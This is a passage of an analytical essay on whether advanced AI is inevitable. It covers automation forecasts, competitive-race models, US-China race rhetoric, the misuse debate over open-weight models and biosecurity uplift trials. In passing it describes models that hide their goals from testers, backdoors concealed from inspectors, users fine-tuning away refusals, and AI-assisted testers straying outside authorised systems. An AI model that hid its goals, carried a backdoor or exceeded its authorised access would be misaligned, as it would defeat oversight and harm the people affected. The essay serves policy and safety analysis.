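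This argument about cost is plausible if the robots clean well and cheaply, but it does not cover law or preference. A state could require a human doctor to sign every prescription, however cheap the alternative became. The essay responds that countries which hold back will fall far behind the rest, so here the argument relies on competition between states.

The argument also moves from probability to certainty when it says that AIs that replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". A conclusion that rests on a likely premise is no more than likely. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that autonomous systems become cheaper than assisted workers in nearly every job, an 80 per cent chance that, if they do, no lasting agreement stops companies from building them, and an 80 per cent chance that, if nothing stops them, the whole economy adopts them.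 The chance of full automation by this route is then about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented and could reasonably be higher, but "inevitable" would require all three steps to be certain.

Drago thinks AI that assists people might stay competitive. It has more potential customers, so its makers might improve it faster, much as solar panels became cheaper with mass production. He admits he can't guarantee this. He also relied on the poor performance of autonomous agents in 2025, which is now weaker evidence for his view. In April 2025, Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to play an arbitrary new video game. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, during 2027.

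### Whether to hasten it

Drago objects that people who believe an outcome is inevitable don't need to work for it. He compares the founders of Mechanize with Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable".

There is no contradiction if only the date is open. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, as they must, because nobody could hasten an event whose date was fixed. But if a company can hasten automation, a government can presumably delay it. Step 6 offers a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others, and leaves out slowing it down. They return to that option only in the short closing section, where they reject it because the benefits of automation would be so large.

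So the advice depends entirely on step 7, which inevitability does not support. If a dam is certain to fail one day, the people living below it still want time to move. The essay describes serious benefits: abundance, relief from chronic pain, and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. If automation would bring them, every year of delay harms people it would have helped. Someone deciding whether to hasten automation therefore has to weigh a year of those benefits against a year of preparation, whether or not automation is inevitable.

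Drago cites Barnett's own earlier writing as a reason for caution. Barnett had estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that people could live on investments, charity and redistribution, because governments already tax the rich to fund welfare. If so, the benefits will depend on welfare policy as well as machines, and anyone who wants to speed up automation should explain why the policy will be ready in time.

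*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply, accepts much of the determinism but rejects the advice. It argues that the way a society produces things shapes how people live in it. For example, rice needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms, and governments that get their revenue from natural resources tend to take better care of the resources than of their citizens. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may therefore have little reason to treat them well. Barnett and colleagues make a similar claim about the effects of technology when they write that certain social structures "must emerge" at given stages of development. Their determinism gives them a strong reason to ask which structures would emerge once nobody needs human workers, but they don't consider this.

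The same reply uses the end of the British Empire to argue that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that the founders of Mechanize describe themselves as carried along by a process they are choosing to speed up. It does not argue for stopping AI, and it counts the lives that self-driving cars could save as a reason against delay.

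Erdil had drawn a more careful distinction in an April 2025 interview with Patel. He said that some things, such as languages and religions, depend on what people happened to do centuries ago, while others, including the end of slavery, depend mostly on economic conditions. He noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel objected that ancient Rome had combined a complex economy with slavery on a huge scale. When Patel asked whether someone worried that AI workers might suffer should therefore give up, Erdil said no and suggested giving present systems good values and building the capacity to intervene later, which leaves more room for choice than the essay does.

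### An older claim

People were calling the arrival of superhuman AI inevitable long before language models existed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea through people they call transformationalists, who expect general AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable.

The earliest forerunner of this argument is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what Fisher and Severini call the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. The singularity is a point at which machines surpass human beings and ordinary history ends. Vinge said that no one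 could yet predict how it would come about, and that this was not important. Ten years later he offered three mechanisms: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion in which AI improves itself, and the human desire for competitive advantage.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn the first of these into a law. He accepted that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argued that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve and will level off. An S-curve looks much like an exponential in its early stages, so past data can't easily settle the dispute. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. Modis expected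 Internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90.

Fisher and Severini use the philosopher Nick Bostrom as their example of a weak transformationalist. In 2009 he made the prediction conditional on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely. Fisher and Severini suspect that stronger beliefs entered his later work through surveys of AI experts, many of whom the surveyors had recruited at conferences they ran. This recruitment method is a reason to trust the surveys less, but a forecaster who gives a probability can at least revise it.

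Barnett and colleagues reach a strong transformationalist conclusion but assume less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Their essay does not depend on an exponential curve, and Erdil and Besiroglu both doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion when Patel interviewed them in 2025. The essay relies mainly on competitive advantage, one of Vinge's three mechanisms. Modis's objection therefore does not apply to it, because full automation could be inevitable even if it came slowly. Relying on competitive advantage also means that the essay does not predict when full automation will happen.

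Fisher and Severini, like O'Sullivan, think that believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about, but they stress rivalry more than investment. A government that thinks someone is bound to build general AI has a strong reason to build it first.

### Whether and when

The founders of Mechanize have disagreed widely about dates. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a discussion between Barnett and Erdil at Epoch AI, their former research group. They estimated when AI would push American economic growth above 5 per cent a year. Barnett's median estimate was 2035 to 2040, and Erdil's was 2055 to 2060.

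Erdil has since moved his forecasts earlier. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. According to Patel, Erdil's median estimate for full automation in November 2026 was 2040, even though full automation is harder because it includes physical work.

A median of 2040 means a 50 per cent chance of full automation by that year. It does not imply that the chance ever reaches 100 per cent, which "inevitable" would require. Someone could share Erdil's median and still think there was a 10 per cent chance that full automation never happens. If a treaty moved the median from 2040 to 2070, Barnett and colleagues could still be right that full automation will eventually happen, but most people now in the middle of their careers would have retired before it did.

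People who expect AI soon are not necessarily determinists either. In the same conversation, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put it above 50 per cent and expected people to lose control of AI within a couple of years. But that prediction was conditional on nobody substantially slowing the AI companies down.

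## The argument that competition forces everyone to build AI

The founders of Mechanize base their case for inevitability mostly on competitive advantage. Executives and officials often make the same argument more briefly, saying that if we do not build AI, someone else will. This leaves out who would build it, why, and how soon. Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism is the most careful version of the argument because it specifies the conditions under which competition leaves people little choice.

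### What competition selects

In a February 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled that his doctoral department at Cornell dismissed technological determinism as a straw man. The department's methods suited the study of single inventions, but he wanted to know why, over the long run, buildings get taller, materials last longer and transport gets faster. He compared the dispute to one in a science of waves. Researchers who study the ripples made by wind and thrown rocks might laugh at a colleague who thinks the Moon moves the sea but can't say how, yet the tides are real and need an explanation. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind long-run changes in technology.

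His theory has three conditions. First, groups must compete hard enough, in war or trade, that the losers give up resources or independence. Second, a new technology must allow new ways of organising an army, economy or state. Third, some of those ways must give the groups that adopt them an advantage over the rest.

When all three conditions hold, any group can still ignore the technology at first. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. Its neighbours either copy it or lose resources to it. Eventually nearly every surviving society uses the technology, including some that would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe was answering an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door. He agreed, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

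People usually adapt to competition before it defeats them. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane to see whether it crashes. Adapting early makes the theory harder to test. When a government buys a weapon because it fears a rival, one historian can attribute the purchase to competition and another to the government's ideology, and Dafoe admits that the historical record often fits both explanations.

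This kind of competition selects for power rather than welfare. Farming spread across most of the world, but Dafoe cites evidence that the median person's health got worse for much of the time between its invention and the Industrial Revolution. His theory therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to welcome whatever competition produces.

### Japan and the steamships

To test the theory on a society that had chosen to resist competitive pressure, Dafoe picked Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the Japanese forgot the technology. Historians dispute that, but Japanese weapons did fall far behind Western ones.

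In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move upwind without sails, and demanded that the country open itself to trade. By Dafoe's account, Perry demonstrated his cannon and handed out white flags for the Japanese to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, which restored the emperor and committed Japan to modernising. The new government sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry, and within several decades Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

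All three conditions held in 1853. A foreign power was threatening Japan, steam had made a new kind of navy possible, and a country without such a navy could not defend its harbours. Feenberg uses Japan's reforms to ask whether imported machines eroded Japanese values, whereas Dafoe uses them to explain why Japan imported the machines.

The case is also good evidence that societies have a choice. Wiblin pointed out that Japan could fall behind for so long only because it was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat much sooner. So for about two centuries the first condition barely held, and Japan's rulers neglected a technology that was decisive elsewhere. A delay that long would satisfy most people who want to slow AI down. The case fits Dafoe's theory well, but it is hard to reconcile with the Mechanize essay's claim that no society can hold out against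 an overwhelming advantage.

After 1853, competition pushed Japan towards modern ships, guns and factories, but it did not settle how the country would respond. Several groups fought over that, and rule in the emperor's name was only one possible outcome.

Dafoe concedes that few cases are as clear as this one. His other example is Britain's electricity supply, which Hughes also studied. Dafoe says Britain kept its local systems until they became too expensive, and he dates the change to the Second World War. But in 1926, in peacetime, Parliament had already created a body to build a national grid, so cost probably mattered more than the threat of war.

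### What Dafoe says about AI

Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he works for one of the competitors. He thinks people have had little control over when the main breakthroughs in AI happened. Researchers had long understood gradient descent, the method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, but it had little effect until computing became cheap. Any doctoral student could then experiment, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later than they did. The objection to Mechanize's dating of GPT-4 applies here too, since the price of computing depends partly on how much people invest in chips.

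Dafoe applies the same reasoning to safety research. People worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies would have needed something similar anyway. He suggests that without the safety researchers it might have arrived about two years later. He still thinks safety research is a good bet, but he wants more of it to go to problems that the market won't solve in time, such as a model that hides its goals from the people testing it. He compares this work to the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car.

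Dafoe leaves more room for choice over what kind of AI people build. He treats AGI as a large set of possible systems and thinks developers can influence which abilities come first. They might build an AI that is very good at helping rivals reach agreements but mediocre at materials science, or one with the opposite strengths. He favours investing early in cooperative skill. Some safety researchers would prefer that skill to come later, because a socially naive AI would be easier to manage.

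He also allows for some choice over whether countries compete. He says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about losing ground to an adversary are still powerful in domestic politics. If countries coordinated, they could limit even imperfectly aligned AI to safe uses, but without coordination, great powers in conflict could still use perfectly obedient AI systems against each other. Coordination would remove the first condition of his theory, but it is hard to achieve because competition also makes rivals reluctant to trust each other.

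### A race between two teams

Dafoe's theory explains why groups adopt a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully competing teams would build AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

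Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by going just below 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The follower therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. This stops when the leader reaches 0.4. The follower could then win only by going below 0.2, which is worth no more than the 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, it gets by losing, so the leader wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

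The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the lead and the enmity are both 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *µ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Everyone knows all capabilities | Nobody knows any capabilities |
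|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 67% | 50% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 42% | 0% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 83% | 80% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 67% | 60% |

Information about rivals increases the danger in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Raising *µ* reduces the danger because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

The most capable team wins in every version of the model, so by racing, the teams accept a higher risk of disaster without changing who builds AI first. A team might cut its precautions to stop a worse team from winning, but in this model the same team would win either way.

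The model assumes that someone else will build AI, so it can't support that claim. In it, no team can decline to build, wait a year or sign an agreement. The model does show that safety can vary enormously even if AI's arrival is certain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

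There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind chose less safe development. The follower in the model faces a similar temptation. But the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Every version of the game also included a rival to outpace, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act if competition were weaker.

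### Who is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has warned for years about describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. The paper also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

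His more recent criticism is harsher. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling one version of the race story a "dangerous fiction", the version in which the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner would dominate permanently. The article draws on a paper he wrote with the article's author and others.

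Much of the article is about who benefits from the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. These examples are a reason to check the claim, but they don't refute it.

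Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Several Chinese chief executives say they want AGI, but their companies have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

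Published plans are an imperfect guide to what a government will do. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips, though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". Dafoe's theory also doesn't require China to want AGI, because a country that puts AI into its factories and weapons faster than its rivals will put pressure on them regardless. The evidence does weaken the narrower claim, on which many American arguments depend, that China would build superintelligence at about the same time even if American companies slowed down.

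If the most intense competition is among American companies, it is easier to govern, because a single government can impose one rule on all of them, whereas Japan had no such authority to appeal to when Perry arrived.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the story could become true because people believe it. American officials who believe China is racing will spend more, drop safeguards and refuse to cooperate. Chinese officials will notice and do the same, and the Americans will take this as confirmation. There is already some sign of this, though it comes from a single conversation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made things very hard for people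 in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that underestimates its lead takes more risk than it needs to. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4 but believes its lead is only 0.2, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. Race rhetoric can also raise enmity by persuading each side that the other's success would be a catastrophe.

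However, once governments act on the belief that they are in a race, the pressure to compete is real. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says belief in a decisive strategic advantage drives hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Showing that the race began as a fiction would not remove the resulting data centres or distrust.

### When the conditions would fail

Dafoe's conditions fail if the advantage is small or brief. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. The best evidence would be how long leads last and how profitable they are. If a company six months behind keeps its customers and investors, being first is not worth much. Quick imitation has a mixed effect on safety, though, because it makes losing less damaging, which should lower enmity, but also keeps the follower close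 behind. In the model, safety improves only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

A rule that binds every company could also weaken competition among them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the possible effect during the period between AI automating machine learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company in Gan's model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that goes faster improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same pace for all three, chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent, because safety researchers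 would have more time to work before each new level of capability.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that companies do race so hard, but it indicates how much of the danger competition could account for if they did. Removing only the contest for first place closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between 75 and 4 per cent. If the racing risk starts at 25 per cent, the same change closes 69 per cent of the gap.

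One company acting alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. A voluntary agreement can have the same weakness. Nvidia and five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. If a company slowed down for a long time without losing its position, that would be evidence of weaker competition. The delays that AI companies announced in 2026 are too short and too recent to show whether a company can do this.

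An agreement on speed would also need inspectors who could detect cheating before it produced a useful lead. If they can find a secret project within two months, and the project needs a year to produce such a lead, the other signatories have time to respond. If detection takes a year and a useful lead takes two months, every signatory has a reason to cheat first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this difficulty by assuming that rivals can observe a company's internal AI systems only after a delay. Governments could measure the delay by hiding test projects and recording how long inspectors took to find them.

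Opinion is divided on whether such inspection is feasible between countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating and proposes an arrangement with China that includes verification and controls on computing power. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI. One of the alternatives it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Dafoe warns that a developer could hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes an AI's behaviour, so well that a rival inspecting the system would miss it. Such backdoors would make it very hard to verify what an AI will do, but it may be easier to check how many chips a data centre is running and for how long.

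Verification needs openness, which Armstrong and colleagues found could make a race more dangerous. Openness avoids this danger if it comes with a binding limit, because a leader who sees a rival close behind then gains nothing by cutting corners. Gan finds that publishing the technology itself would slow companies down even without a limit. If every company released its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some research, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

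Dafoe's determinism is therefore conditional. "Someone else will build it" is a prediction about particular rivals, and it can be true in one decade and false in another. An adviser who told the shogun in 1750 that Japan had to match Western cannon at once or lose its independence would have been wrong. The same advice was right in 1853, because Western military competition had by then reached Japan. A forecast that competition will force companies to build superintelligence likewise depends on who is competing and what they gain by winning, so a rule that changed either would change the forecast.

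## Misuse: whether the danger lies in the user or the invention

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Even a system that does exactly what people ask could contribute to a disaster if somebody asks it for help with an attack. Two influential arguments about misuse seem to rest on opposite views of technology. Defenders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, usually attribute the harm to users and their circumstances. In Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the danger comes from inventions that could wreck civilisation even if almost everyone wanted to prevent that. Neither argument covers AI systems with goals of their own.

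### What a model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argues that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a swindler emails people to get them to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

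They make the same argument about biology. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. In their view, the alarming information is already on the Internet, and the hard part is the practical work. Even a model that never said anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that misleading but true content on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false content.

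Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, have improved for two decades, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If these tools provide most of the protection, it matters less whether an email came from an open or closed model.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Their list at first also included sexual images of adults who had not consented, but they corrected it because a model can't detect whether someone has consented. A developer can still block all nude images without losing much, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd.

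Such decisions depend on how many harmless requests a developer is willing to turn away. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, so it fails to comply with nearly one harmless request in five. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is worth doing.

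### Context without neutrality

Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish a swindler from a marketer. Their comparison resembles the slogan that guns don't kill people, but the slogan's claim that technology is neutral is much stronger, because it attributes the whole difference between good and bad results to the user.

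An invented example shows why the neutrality claim doesn't follow. Suppose a swindler pays $5 for the labour of writing an email tailored to one victim, and each email brings in $2 on average. Nobody sends such emails, because they lose money. A model then cuts the cost to ten cents, so each email makes an average profit of $1.90. The swindler now has a reason to send them, despite being no greedier than before and even though the model can't recognise phishing. Design can change who can do something and what it costs them, as the price of Winner's tomato harvester did for Californian growers.

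Tools can also change how people behave. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. Everyone then spent eight hours attacking identical copies of one network. The participants with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines, but they also strayed much more often into systems they had no permission to test.

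Because the AI was randomly assigned, differences in intention probably don't explain the straying. The AI didn't act alone either. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent without a person, it never gained a foothold on an internal machine, and the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The participants were not novices, so the experiment can't show what AI does for beginners. But it is good evidence against the idea that a tool only carries out what its user already meant to do.

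The phishing argument has also become weaker as models carry out more of the attack. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were mostly thinking of a model that writes one email. An agent that researches the victim, writes the message and builds the page behind the link has most of the context that such a model lacks. A careful attacker could divide the job among several accounts so that no one session looked suspicious, but this takes effort and would leave traces if one company ran all the sessions.

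### Six steps to marginal risk

If harm depends on context, a model's ability to produce something dangerous is not enough to show that releasing the model would do harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to what closed models, web search and other existing technologies already allow. The paper sets out a six-step framework and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

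| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Name the threat and the attackers** | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures |
| **2. Describe the risk without open models** | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and simpler AI tools |
| **3. Describe existing defences** | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
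| **4. Look for evidence of added risk** | No known successful case | Vast numbers of images, many made by non-experts |
| **5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves** | Defenders can search for flaws with the same models | Very hard, because the models run on a phone |
| **6. State assumptions** | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Released models stay in circulation |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models pose low marginal risk in the detection of software flaws and considerable marginal risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. This difference would be hard to explain if open models were fully neutral tools. The paper's framework treats a model's properties, the attackers and the defences as joint causes of harm.

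Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. Their own low risk estimate for software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that improving capabilities would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Applying it to current models would require repeating step 4 of the analysis.

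Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models: more people can get them, users can customise them more, users can run them on their own machines, developers can't take them back, and developers can't monitor how people use them. The benefits are that researchers can examine the model, hospitals can keep patients' data on site, and a few companies no longer decide alone what a model may do. But customisation also lets a user train away a model's refusals, so Beam's 88.9 per cent applies to the model as Reflection AI released it, and not necessarily to the versions other people will run.

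The choice of baseline is the weakest part of the method. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each release a model that adds 10 per cent to the existing risk. Each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together the releases raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing the latest model with the web of 2022, rather than with last month's model, would reveal this increase.

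Reflection AI used marginal risk in deciding to release Beam. A trial with 20 participants and no laboratory work compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model. Mean scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but both medians were zero and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial found no evidence that Beam helps an attacker more than Kimi does, though 20 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Comparing the two models also can't show whether Kimi was safe to release.

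A comparison with models that are already public relies on a fact, because nobody can recall them. If a company instead compares its model with one it expects a rival to release, it relies on a forecast that may be no better than "someone else will build it". In that case, a defence of openness that began by locating the danger in users also depends on the autonomy claim.

### Whether AI helps novices

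The best evidence on marginal risk comes from experiments that compare people who have AI with people who have only the Internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the Internet alone and 77 to use the Internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

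Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or doubling it, but is hard to reconcile with a fivefold improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

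Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific background to answer written questions and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience to do longer tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the Internet.

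These results appear to support Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that the laboratory was the hard part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reread the conversations and notebooks from one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants had to make a choice on the computer before they could begin the manual work. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step chose correctly, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most of them lacked manual skill.

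According to the notebooks, many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 then used a wrong combination. Four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41 per cent instead of 21. Those 29 may have been more capable in general, so the others might have failed later anyway. Still, the models' advice had often been bad, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

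This changes what the trial shows about context. A better model might do little about a shortage of manual skill, which is part of the user's circumstances, but bad advice is a property of the model, and developers are steadily correcting it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a controlled trial that also suggests the model matters. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold, although the study reported no test of significance. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia and colleagues at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

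More help for novices would not raise the danger in the same proportion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a future repeat of the trial, and they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if the repeat found a fivefold improvement. This is only their judgement, but it is consistent with both the tool and the circumstances mattering. The likelihood would not change if the tool made no difference, and it might rise about fivefold if an attacker faced no other obstacles.

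### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't undo an invention.

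Bostrom's leading example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material that is difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the idea, and others would soon have found it anyway. Governments would have had to ban materials that are in every house.

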